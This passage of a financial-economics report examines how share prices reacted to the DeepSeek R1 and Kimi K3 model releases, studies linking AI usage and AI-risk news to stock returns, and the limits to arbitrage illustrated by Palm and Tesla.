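On Monday, July 20, Zhipu fell another 19.6% and MiniMax another 11.8%, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*. Their two-day losses were 42% and 26%. A second fall is compatible with efficiency if nobody could have predicted it on Friday evening. There was new information on Monday, including a preview of a new Alibaba model that Alibaba ranked second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported.

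Some of Zhipu's loss also came too early for K3 to explain. Taboga's figure, a fall of 35.1%, runs from the close on July 15 to the close on July 17. Removing Friday's fall leaves

(1 − 0.351)/(1 − 0.285) ≈ 0.91

or a loss of about 9% on July 16, when trading in Hong Kong ended before Moonshot's announcement. Either the news leaked or something else was troubling shareholders. Zhang (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索*, argues that Kimi was only the trigger. Zhipu had spent over 93% of the money from its January listing by the end of June, and in July it raised about HK$31 billion more by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each. Investors had accepted large losses because Zhipu was growing fast and there were few listed AI laboratories to choose from. K3 suggested that a technical lead might last only weeks. By Friday's close the shares stood at HK$1,107, 30% below what buyers had paid earlier that month.

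### News about chips and news about competition

Taboga's returns run from the close on the first date to the close on the last. A dash means the company was not yet listed.

| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
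| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but the heaviest losses moved from chipmakers to rival laboratories. Taboga's explanation is that the two models carried different economic news. Spending on AI computing can be written as

number of tasks × computing per task × price of computing

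R1 seemed to show that each task could require much less computing than investors had assumed. If the number of tasks stayed the same, AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia would earn less. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) asks how many top-end chips a developer needs to build a state-of-the-art model, which was the question that worried shareholders.

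K3 gave much less reason to revise that term. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Fable 5. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model to complete a standard set of evaluations. Running the whole set cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared.

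Customers therefore gained another supplier of near-frontier AI at roughly the going price. A new supplier can take sales from existing ones, or force them to cut prices, without reducing the number of chips the industry needs. K3 itself needs a lot of chips. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, by Ji and Pedone, quotes the analyst Max Weinbach as saying that running it well takes Nvidia systems costing $4 million to $6 million per rack.

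The same reasoning helps explain which laboratories suffered. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it, and the company had little else to sell. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but they have cloud services, apps and existing customers, so they can earn money from AI even if another company has the best model. Futures tied to the unlisted Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%.

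The two kinds of news overlap. R1 was partly news about competition, since OpenAI cut its prices twice within days, according to Mercer and colleagues. Stronger competition among laboratories can eventually reduce demand for chips, because laboratories with thinner profits can afford less computing. Some investors apparently feared this in July 2026. Chip shares lost about 10% in one week that month on worries that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for computing, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article.

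But chip shares were already selling off before K3's release, as Gordon (2026) pointed out in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. Nvidia was down only 1.2% on the day by early Friday afternoon in New York. Unless it fell much further before the close, most of its 4.6% loss came on Thursday, when K3 was public for at most the last few hours of trading.

Taboga acknowledges such problems. Companies were publishing quarterly results in both periods, and the July window also included the wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news could have hidden part of a model's effect as easily as exaggerated it, so Taboga doesn't treat the falls even as upper bounds on that effect. The windows are also based on market commentary about when prices moved, so they are more likely to contain a large move.

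The returns are also not adjusted for the market. With a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return would be −17.0 + 3.0 = −14.0% in 2025 and −4.6 + 3.0 = −1.6% in 2026. The 2026 figure is too small to distinguish from ordinary movement. The adjustment may remove too much, because fears about AI probably caused some of the market's fall. Still, the evidence that R1 lowered Nvidia's share price is much stronger than the evidence that K3 did.

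### Did later events bear out the falls?

Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected chip demand to fall were wrong. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter that ended on January 25, 2026, up 73% from a year earlier, which implies about $39 billion in the quarter that ended just before the shares fell. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion, nearly three times that $39 billion, and 93% of it came from data centres.

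Nvidia's share price recovered as well. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* puts the one-day loss at roughly $590 billion, which implies that the 17.0% fall took Nvidia's market value from about $3.47 trillion to $2.88 trillion. On August 27, 2026, six weeks after K3, its market value passed $5.4 trillion, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). The company had just forecast revenue growth of 70% for its next financial year, while analysts had expected 45%. Later prices are less useful for judging the two reactions, partly because Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had stepped down as chief executive by the November results (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

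Closed models, whose owners keep the weights private, also gained users. Taboga estimated usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. The four US laboratories are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from four US laboratories | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
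| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share of tokens barely changed in the year after R1, then fell sharply in six months, although their usage kept growing. Most of the fall probably came before K3, which was released only a few days before the last week in the table began. Shareholders should care more about the share of spending than the share of tokens. According to a study that Taboga cites, closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones in mid-2025. If that ratio still held, and all the other models were priced like open ones, the four laboratories would have received about 64% of spending with 23% of the tokens. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, so its figures may exaggerate how fast the rest of the market is changing.

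### How cheaper AI can raise demand for chips

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power found many more uses. Taboga argues that the same happened with AI. Whether it does depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that the computing needed per task falls by a factor of k and that prices fall with it. If the number of tasks then rises by a factor of k^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, total computing changes by a factor of

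k^ε/k = k^(ε − 1)

If computing per task falls tenfold and the elasticity of demand is 0.7, the number of tasks rises fivefold and the industry needs half as much computing. If the elasticity is 1.3, the number of tasks rises twentyfold and the industry needs twice as much. The January 2025 sell-off makes sense if investors thought the elasticity was probably below 1.

Nvidia's revenue growth is consistent with an elasticity above 1 but doesn't prove it. AI models also became much more capable after R1, and they used more tokens per task as they reasoned for longer and worked as agents. Demand for chips might have tripled even if computing had not become more efficient. The release of K3, an open-weight model near the frontier, provides more direct evidence, though on a smaller scale. Caixin's *Kimi新发模型K3暂停新用户订阅 其他大模型公司股价下挫* (2026) reported that within days, demand for K3 had left Moonshot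 short of computing power and forced it to restrict new subscriptions.

### Why the recovery does not prove a mistake

It is tempting to conclude that investors got R1 wrong, but a share price can fall for good reason and still recover. Suppose that on January 27 investors thought Nvidia was worth $3.47 trillion if demand for chips held up, and $1.5 trillion if cheap training cut it sharply. The market value after the fall then implies a 30% chance of the bad outcome:

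0.70 × 3.47 + 0.30 × 1.5 ≈ $2.88 trillion

Demand held up, but it would have done so 70% of the time even if investors had been right to see a 30% risk of it falling. A single outcome can't show whether the true risk was 30% or 3%.

Part of the recovery was to be expected even without good news. If shareholders required a return of 15% a year for holding such a risky share, Nvidia's value would grow from $2.88 trillion to about $3.6 trillion in the 19 months to August 2026, which is more than it was worth before the fall. Later news also contributed, including the huge spending plans that AI companies announced after R1.

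The better argument that investors overreacted rests on what they could have known that day. DeepSeek published the cost figure itself and said that it excluded earlier research, and Jevons's argument was 160 years old. This makes an overreaction plausible, but only a long run of similar shocks could establish one. DeepSeek's next cheap model, V4, provides only a hint. It came out in April 2026 and costs $0.87 per million output tokens, yet Gordon reported that it shocked markets less than its predecessor. Investors may have decided that cheap models don't threaten chip demand, or they may have expected V4.

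### Companies that use AI, and Chinese shares

If R1 made AI cheaper, companies that buy AI should have gained. Zhao tested this on US companies other than AI developers and their hardware suppliers. Companies counted as highly exposed to generative AI if their managers or analysts had mentioned it in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024. Between January 21 and 28, 2025, the highly exposed companies' abnormal returns were about 1.2 percentage points higher than the others'. For the 733 highly exposed companies, that amounts to roughly $200 billion, or a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. The AI developers and hardware suppliers left out of the test had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

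The gains were larger at companies that were short of money and at those with secrets to protect, since both have more reason to want a free model they can run on their own computers. Exposed companies were more likely to discuss adopting open models in later earnings calls, and analysts raised their forecasts for these companies. Zhao found no significant difference in the six trading days before the release, even though V3's cost was already public. President Trump took office on the day R1 came out, but exposure measures built from words about tariffs or the election did not predict returns.

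Exposed companies continued to outperform over the following month, which Zhao takes as a sign that the first reaction was not an overreaction. As with the drift after ChatGPT's release, though, prices may have adjusted slowly or responded to further news about DeepSeek and its imitators.

Zhao found an even larger effect among Chinese companies, which had no legal access to ChatGPT and so gained more from a capable domestic model. When Zhao asked listed companies about DeepSeek on two Chinese investor platforms, 925 replied. Of these, 23.2% had deployed it and 31.6% planned to, although companies with good news to report were probably more likely to reply.

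K3's release split Chinese shares much more sharply. Zhipu and MiniMax fell for a second day on July 20, while the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation rose as much as 5.4% in Shanghai because investors expected competition among laboratories to increase spending on chips.

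## Have shares with more AI exposure earned predictable returns?

Predictable returns challenge the semi-strong form more directly than a large reaction to news, such as Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek released R1. If a public measure of AI exposure forecasts which shares will do better next week or next month, the higher returns may be compensation for risk, the result of prices adjusting too slowly or, in a short sample, luck.

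Borri and colleagues report the largest such pattern so far. Between March 2024 and March 2026, shares that tended to rise when AI use grew later returned 0.604 percentage points a week more than shares that tended to fall.

### From tokens to portfolios

The researchers licensed data from OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models. The data cover 380 trillion tokens that customers used between January 2024 and April 2026, across more than 400 models. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Its weekly volume rose from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion over the period. The calculation has four steps:

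1. Measure each week's growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in the number of users. Rescale each series to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combine them into one number, the AI factor: 0.665 × tokens + 0.559 × dollars + 0.496 × users. A statistical method called principal component analysis chooses these weights to capture as much of the three series' variation as one number can, in this case 56.5%.
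2. For each share, fit the market model with one extra term to the latest 13 weeks of returns, R = α + β × M + b × A + e. A is the AI factor, so b measures how strongly the share moves with AI use once the market's effect is removed.
3. Sort the shares by b into five groups of about 680.
4. Hold each group for a week, giving larger companies more weight, then repeat from step 2.

The table shows average weekly returns over 108 weeks. The last column adjusts for the market and five traits that tend to predict returns: size, price relative to book value, profitability, investment, and momentum (the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well).

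| Sensitivity to AI use | Return above the safe rate | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −0.163% | −0.306% |
| Second | +0.147% | +0.004% |
| Third | +0.197% | +0.003% |
| Fourth | +0.279% | +0.064% |
| Highest fifth | +0.441% | +0.220% |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.604% | 0.526% |

The gap of 0.604% is 2.85 times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. More than half of the adjusted gap comes from the poor returns of the lowest fifth. An investor who bought only the most exposed shares would have earned an adjusted 0.22% a week, which is not quite statistically significant.

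The groups differ from a typical list of AI shares. In the S&P 500, AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, had the highest average sensitivity, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. Expedia and the power company NRG Energy were near the top, while the chipmaker AMD was near the bottom. Retail had the most positive sensitivity of any industry, and high technology as a whole was close to zero.

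Some of this ranking is probably noise, because 13 weekly returns are too few to estimate a sensitivity precisely. Noise pushes volatile shares towards both ends of the ranking, and the shares at both ends were about twice as volatile as those in the middle. But sorting on pure noise would not produce a gap in later returns, so noise probably shrinks the measured gap.

### How large is 60 basis points a week?

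Compounded over 52 weeks, the gap comes to

1.00604⁵² − 1 ≈ 37% a year

The adjusted gap is about 31%. The adjusted and unadjusted gaps are both several times what investors have historically earned for holding shares instead of safe debt. The gap's standard error implies a standard deviation of about 2.2% a week, or 16% a year. Without compounding, the average gap is about 31% a year, roughly twice its yearly standard deviation. For the US stock market as a whole, the historical ratio of excess return to standard deviation is about 0.4.

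Two years of data leave a lot of room for error. By repeatedly resampling the weeks, the researchers put the gap between 24.1 and 96.6 basis points a week, or between 13% and 65% a year. Their estimate has also changed slightly. In July, Yale University's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens reveals how the technology is transforming financial markets* (2026) reported a gap of 0.64% a week.

The result holds in several tests of whether it is a side effect of the AI boom. The gap hardly changes when the researchers compare companies only within their industries (54.1 basis points), and it grows when they allow for Google searches about AI (69.1). Chip shares may explain more of it. Allowing for their returns when estimating each share's sensitivity cuts the gap to 35.0 basis points, and to 26.0 after the usual adjustment, which chance could easily produce.

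### Risk, good surprises or slow reaction?

Investors may demand a higher return on shares that lose value when AI disappoints. This requires AI disappointments to come when investors are already badly off, perhaps because much of their savings is in AI shares. But investors could also accept a lower return if advances in AI put people out of work, because shares that rise with AI use would then be a kind of insurance. Leonid Kogan and Dimitris Papanikolaou found in 2014 that shares which gain from better and cheaper equipment earn lower returns. Borri and colleagues show that their AI factor is nearly unrelated to that older measure, so the reward for AI risk could still be positive. However, a reward of 31% a year seems too large for a risk that investors could reduce by owning fewer of these shares.

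Good surprises need much less to explain the gap. When the AI factor rose by one standard deviation, the highest fifth's estimated sensitivity implied a return 6.24 points above the lowest fifth's. News about AI therefore had to beat investors' expectations in an average week by only

0.604/6.24 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations

If three quarters of that 6.24-point difference is noise, the figure rises to about 0.4. That is still believable for a period in which weekly token use on OpenRouter grew more than a thousandfold. Even investors who made the best possible forecast in early 2024 could have been pleasantly surprised repeatedly over the next two years.

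Model releases provide a partial test. The researchers compared 29 releases from five frontier companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) with 36 from other developers. The table shows how much the most exposed shares beat the least exposed ones.

| Period | Frontier releases | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Release day and the next trading day | 0.70% | 0.38% |
| Release day to five trading days later | 1.73% | 0.98% |
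| The same six days, after adjustment | 0.93% | 0.25% |

Excluding the weeks that contained a frontier release reduces the gap from 60.4 to 34.3 basis points. The release calendar suggests there were about 27 such weeks. If so, the gap averaged about 140 basis points in those weeks, and a quarter of the weeks accounted for more than half of the total. One would expect this pattern if frontier models kept turning out better than investors had thought. A reward for risk could also arrive mostly in release weeks, when the risk is greatest, but it is harder to see why it would be so large.

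The remaining 34.3 basis points show that the gap isn't just a response to a few famous launches. Surprises could still explain the remainder, because investors also learn about AI from earnings reports, spending plans and customers' experience.

There is some evidence that prices reacted slowly to releases. Only 0.70 of the 1.73 points came in the first two days. Four ordinary days at 34.3 basis points a week would add about 0.27 points, which leaves roughly 0.75 points of unexplained drift. But the 1.73 points have a standard error of about half a point. Exposed shares also gained about 0.4 points on the day before an average release, which slow reaction can't explain.

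Slow reaction by investors does not explain the results for different kinds of shares well. The gap falls to 29.3 basis points when every company counts equally, which gives more weight to the small companies with few analysts that investors are most likely to neglect. After adjustment, it falls to a statistically insignificant 18.9. The gap averages 10.0 basis points in other developed countries' markets and an insignificant 5.0 in emerging markets. In China the estimate is −15.9 basis points, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

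A sharper test would compare weeks after fast growth in AI use with weeks after slow growth. If prices react slowly to news, exposed shares should do well after good news and badly after bad news. If the returns are instead a reward for risk, they should not depend on whether the latest news was good or bad.

The estimated gap also varies with the kind of AI use, but the difference is not statistically clear. The gap is 51.6 basis points when the researchers measure sensitivity to the use of closed models, and 23.0 for open-weight models. Yale University quotes Borri as saying that the premium depends mostly on frontier use by "sophisticated and professional users". But the two estimates have standard errors of about 20 and 18 basis points. Even if their correlation is 0.5, the difference of 28.6 is only about 1.5 times its own standard error. A real difference would still not show whether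 surprises or risk explained the returns, because both would be greatest at the frontier.

A run of good surprises seems the most likely main cause, but two years of data cannot rule out a smaller reward for risk or some slow price reaction in the days after a release.

### Could investors have measured exposure at the time?

The semi-strong form covers only public information, and the OpenRouter data behind the 60.4 basis points are private. OpenRouter's website publishes token counts and list prices, but not how many customers there were or what they paid. A trader who had saved the website's figures every week could at best have approximated the token part of the AI factor.

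The gap is 49.4 basis points on tokens alone, or 2.3 times its standard error. After adjustment, it falls to 33.5 basis points, or 1.6 times its standard error, which is not statistically significant. The evidence against the semi-strong form of the hypothesis is therefore much weaker than the headline result implies.

Borri and colleagues also calculated the full factor's weights from the whole sample, so they sorted shares in March 2024 partly with data from 2026. A simple average of the three series gives nearly the same gap (58.5 basis points), but it still uses means and standard deviations from the full period. The token version avoids this problem because rescaling a single series changes every share's sensitivity in the same proportion, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

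The choice of measure is harder to correct for. In early 2024 nobody had an obvious reason to rank retailers and power companies by their sensitivity to traffic on a small marketplace for AI models. Researchers can define AI exposure by job tasks, patents, company filings or share prices, and these definitions often give different results. For example, the job scores from the ChatGPT study are almost unrelated to the share price measure. If twenty teams each test a worthless measure, one will probably find a statistically significant result. For this reason, Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued in 2016 that the estimated effect of a newly discovered predictor of returns should be at least 3 times its standard error. The AI gap is 2.85 times its standard error, slightly below that threshold.

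### Do investors earn a reward for exposure to news about AI risks?

News about the dangers of AI could also affect returns. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk or uncertainty. A computer model grouped their vocabulary into 18 topics. Shen kept the 14 about AI risk and matched them to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of possible harms.

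The news fell into only four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. None fell into the category for failures of AI systems, which includes loss of control, so the study can't show whether investors price in the risk of such failures.

For each category, Shen calculated how much more or less news appeared each day than expected from recent days. Much as in the token study, Shen then estimated each share's sensitivity to the unexpected news from three months of daily returns, sorted the shares into five groups and measured their returns over the following month.

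Misinformation was the only category with a consistent effect. The shares most sensitive to it beat the least sensitive by 0.49% to 0.57% a month after adjustment, or about 6% to 7% a year. Before adjustment, the gap was 0.43%, only 1.5 times its standard error.

The category mostly reflects AI policy, despite its name. Its only topic covers elections, government and regulation, and its peaks coincide with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen suggests that more of this news means clearer rules, and that investors demand higher returns for holding shares that do badly when the rules are unclear.

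The study's own estimates do not fit that explanation well. Investors earn a reward for a risk only if the share carries that risk while they hold it. When Shen measured the sensitivities again in the month after sorting, the difference between the top and bottom groups had shrunk by about 95%. This may be partly because Shen paired each trading day's news with the next trading day's return, to avoid using future information. If prices reflect news on the day it appears, the next day's return is mostly noise, and a sensitivity estimated from it will not last.

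Shen's statistical results are more robust than this suggests. A second test varied the estimation period and the adjustments, and the estimated reward was positive and significant in all 30 versions. It also appeared in the period before ChatGPT's release. Shen had argued that misinformation was the most likely of the four categories to matter, so its result was not simply the best of four random tries. There may be a real pattern in returns, but the evidence that it is a reward for AI risk is weak.

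### Did people who took AI seriously early beat the market?

Some people claim to have beaten the market without any statistical measure of AI exposure. The claim is common on the internet forums of the rationalist community, whose members discuss forecasting and the dangers of advanced AI. Many of them expected rapid progress in AI when most investors considered it science fiction. They argue that the market ignored public evidence because it sounded strange, and that anyone who took it seriously could have bought Nvidia early. They also point to members who bought bitcoin in its first years or bet on a crash in February 2020, before Covid-19 reached most Western countries. One member reported making about ten times their stake on that crash.

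If public information made high returns on AI shares predictable, the semi-strong form of the hypothesis failed in an important case. In one forum discussion about investing in AI, a participant named TSMC, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia. Another member later calculated that the six together had returned 60% a year. An AI-themed fund mentioned in the same discussion returned 12% in 2024, less than half as much as the S&P 500. Both choices followed from the same correct belief about AI, so that belief was not enough to pick the right investment.

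How well a stock pick appears to have done can depend on when it is judged. In April 2022, a forum contest asked for investments that would beat the market over the next year. One member proposed buying Tesla, arguing that investors found its robot and AI chip hard to value, but doubted that it would beat an index fund at that price. Another entry was to bet against Tesla because it sold only 1% to 2% of the world's cars. The shares fell from about $335 to $185 in a year and to $145 in two. They were roughly back to their starting price by December 7, 2026, when Xinhua reported a close of $368.12.

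Selection is the main problem with the claim, because people who made a fortune on Nvidia write about it and people who lost money on an AI startup or a badly timed option usually don't. Suppose a community makes ten independent bets, each with a 20% chance of a spectacular win by luck alone. The chance of at least one such win is 89%, and the chance of three or more is 32%. Successful bets on bitcoin, Covid-19 and AI are therefore weak evidence of foresight unless someone also counts the failed bets. Forum members are also unusually likely to work in technology, and many people in technology bought bitcoin and AI shares without any theory about the future of AI.

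High returns may also reflect high risk. Investors often account for this with the Sharpe ratio, the return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. The six-company portfolio had a ratio of 2.0, which is very good. But a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so a portfolio with a true ratio of 0.5 could reach 2.0 with some luck. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) analyses a contest in which teams competed to earn the best return for their risk. The teams' Sharpe ratios varied widely, but a statistical test did not rule out that all the teams were equally skilled.

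A fair test would record everyone's investments in advance, including those of people who later leave the forum or stop posting. It would fix the end date, subtract the return on a portfolio of similar risk, and compare forum members with other technology workers of similar wealth. It would also take a long time. If AI foresight were worth 5 percentage points a year, and the yearly difference from the comparison portfolio had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference would reach twice its standard error only after

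(2 × 20/5)² = 64 years

With sixty-four unrelated bets of the same quality, we could answer the question in one year, but a thousand people who all own Nvidia don't provide that much evidence because they have all made nearly the same bet.

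## If a share price is wrong, what keeps traders from correcting it?

In theory, traders correct a price that is too low by buying and one that is too high by selling. People who bought Nvidia early because they thought investors were underrating AI helped to push its price up. Someone who owns no shares can sell short, but has to pay a fee to borrow them. If a share worth $150 trades at $300, a short seller can gain $150, less the fee. Other traders want the same profit, so their selling should continue until the price is close to $150.

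The limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that hinder traders from correcting a wrong price. For Tesla, the dispute is whether those limits are large enough to keep its share price wrong for years.

### A price that was certainly wrong

Critics can rarely prove that a price is wrong. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler described an exception in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003). On March 2, 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld computer business, to the public. It planned to give its remaining Palm shares to its own shareholders later that year, about 1.5 for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share, since the rest of 3Com could not have a negative value.

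Palm closed that day at $95.06, which made the Palm shares due to each 3Com share worth about $145. But 3Com closed at $81.81. Investors were valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with about $10 a share in cash, at

81.81 − 145 ≈ −$63 a share

or about −$22 billion in total. Newspapers explained the error the next day, yet it took about two months to disappear.

Palm's share price was plainly wrong, and the obvious way to profit was to buy one 3Com share, sell 1.5 Palm shares short and wait. Most traders couldn't do this because so few Palm shares were in circulation that they were very hard to borrow. The borrowing fee eventually reached about 35% a year. Traders could also bet against Palm with options, but option prices already implied a Palm share price far below the one on the stock exchange, so little profit was left.

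### When optimists set the price

Edward Miller's 1977 paper, *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion*, explained how a share price can stay too high. If short selling is hard, pessimists can only avoid the shares, so the price depends on the optimists. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and 1,000 investors are each willing to hold one. Their estimates of its value range evenly from $100 to $500. If nobody can sell short, the 100 most optimistic investors own the shares and the price is $460, the lowest estimate among them. If everyone can also sell one share short, the price is $280. At that price 550 investors want to buy, and they can buy the 100 existing shares and 450 sold short by the other investors.

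The price without short selling is higher when investors disagree more. If their estimates range from $0 to $600, the average is still $300, but the price without short selling rises to $540. Investors disagree about Tesla at least this much, with price targets in early 2026 as low as $25.28.

Tesla shares are easy to borrow, however. Pierson (2018), in *It has never been easier to short Tesla, any takers?*, reported that the fee for borrowing them had fallen to the ordinary level for the first time in over five years. The fee was about 0.3% a year in 2020. On November 5, 2026, the data company ORTEX put it at 0.31%, or $1.14 a year on a $368 share. Lenders could charge much more if many pessimists wanted to borrow Tesla shares and couldn't find any.

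Few investors now bet against Tesla, but in early 2020 its shares had the largest short position of any US company, at $14.5 billion or about 15% of its market value, according to InsideEVs' *Let's Talk About The Tesla Short-Seller Drama*.

| Date | Tesla shares sold short |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 15% of all shares |
| End of 2020 | about 5% of all shares |
| May 2025 | 3.3% of freely traded shares |
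| March 2026 | 1.6% of all shares |
| May 2026 | 2.0% of all shares |
| November 2026 | 2.6% of freely traded shares |

The 2025 figure comes from MarketBeat, and the figures for March and May 2026 are calculated from share counts on the data site Equibles. The March level was a record low, according to Sri's *Tesla Bear Bets Hit Record Low* (2026). Short interest in North American information technology companies averaged 6.44% at the end of January, according to S&P Global's *Short interest in IT stocks reaches 13-month high in January* (2026). Tesla's was 1.7% at the time.

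Miller's argument can still apply if pessimists choose not to sell short or are forbidden to by their rules, as many pension and mutual funds are. But it can't fully explain why a share would stay overpriced when anyone with a brokerage account and enough capital can sell it short for 0.31% a year.

### Right about the value and out of money

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that traders' clients can keep them from correcting a wrong price. Professional traders mostly invest other people's money, and their clients can't easily tell a good trade that has not yet paid off from a bad one. If the price moves further from the correct one, the trader makes a loss and the clients withdraw their money. The trader then has to give up the position just when it offers the most profit.

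Suppose a fund has $100 million from clients and sells 200,000 shares short at $300. Its manager correctly believes that they are worth $150. Ignoring fees and interest, the fund's position depends on the price as follows:

| Share price | Fund's capital | Cost of buying the shares back |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $130 million | $30 million |
| $300 | $100 million | $60 million |
| $450 | $70 million | $90 million |
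| $600 | $40 million | $120 million |

When the price doubles to $600, the fund has lost 60% of its capital, and its short position is three times the capital it has left. Brokers commonly require capital of at least 30% of a short position, or $36 million here, so the fund has barely enough to keep the position open. But its clients ask for their money back. The manager has to buy 200,000 shares at $600 to close the position, which pushes the price up a little further. If the price falls to $150 a year later, the clients have $40 million instead of the $130 million they would have had if they had stayed invested.

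A fund that shorts fewer shares is safer if the price rises, but gains little if it falls. Tesla's shares rose about eightfold in 2020. To hold a short position through that rise without adding money, a fund needed capital of 9.4 times the original position: 7 times to cover the loss, and 2.4 times for margin, at 30% of a position that had grown eightfold. The original position could therefore be at most 10.6% of the fund's capital. If the shares had halved instead, the fund would have gained only 5.3%.

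The research firm S3 Partners estimated that Tesla's short sellers lost about $40 billion in 2020. Teslarati, citing S3's figures, reported that their net losses from 2010 through 2023 were $61.9 billion, including $12.5 billion in 2023. On May 1, 2020, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the company's share price was too high. The shares fell 10% that day to about $47, adjusted for later splits, but ended the year at $235. A trader who shorted the shares at $47 and held the position until the end of the year would have lost about four times its original value.

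A trader who correctly bets that a share will fall can still lose money before it does. Axios' *Lessons in market inefficiency* argued that Tesla's value could hardly have risen by the 41% that its shares gained between November 6, 2024, the day after the US election, and late January. A trader who sold short at the November 6 close of $288.53 was down 66% by mid-December, when the shares closed at $479.86. By April 8, 2025, the shares had fallen to $221.86 and the same position was up 23%. A fund holding that position would have missed the profit if its clients had withdrawn their money in December. The later fall doesn't prove that Axios was right, since new tariffs and boycotts of Tesla had hurt the company in the meantime.

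### How much money does it take to move a price?

In a perfectly efficient market, buying by people with no new information should barely move a price, because others would sell to them at any price above true value. But Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5. Many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares, so few of them sell when prices rise. The effect is smaller for a single company, because investors can switch to other companies' shares. Buying 1% of a company raises its share price by roughly 1%.

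Tesla's entry into the S&P 500 was an unusually large test. S&P Dow Jones Indices announced the entry on November 16, 2020, and it took effect on December 21. Index funds had to buy 13% of the company, worth about $51 billion at the announcement-day price, regardless of what the shares were worth. By the rule of thumb, that should have raised the price by about 13%. It rose 70%, from $408 to $695 (not adjusted for the later split), while the index gained about 2%.

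Part of the difference probably comes from traders who bought in advance to sell to the index funds, and part from news about Tesla, such as Morgan Stanley's upgrade of the shares two days after the announcement because of the company's software business. The timing fits poorly with the semi-strong form of the hypothesis, because it was public knowledge from November 16 that the index funds would have to buy, yet the shares rose only 8% the next day and another 57% over the following month. But they did not fall back once the buying was over, and a year later they were above $900.

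The same rule of thumb suggests that forced buying by short sellers explains little of Tesla's eightfold rise in 2020. Their position shrank from about 15% of the company to about 5%, so their purchases should have raised the price by only roughly 10%.

It also implies that sceptics would have to sell about $146 billion of shares to lower Tesla's price by 10% today. The short position in early November was worth about $27 billion, if roughly 3 billion of Tesla's shares trade freely. But prices can change with almost no trading. If evidence convinced Tesla's present owners that robotaxis would fail, they would no longer value the shares at $368, and sceptics would not need to sell $146 billion of shares to bring the price down.

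An unusual number of individuals own Tesla shares, and press estimates of the proportion held by individuals other than Musk range from about 30% to 40%. In May 2024 the economist Brad DeLong argued that Tesla had become a "meme stock" with virtually no long-term shareholders, whose owners planned to sell within a couple of years (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk has turned Tesla into a meme stock*). That is an overstatement, since index funds hold Tesla for as long as it stays in the index. The share price has also doubled since then, from about $181.

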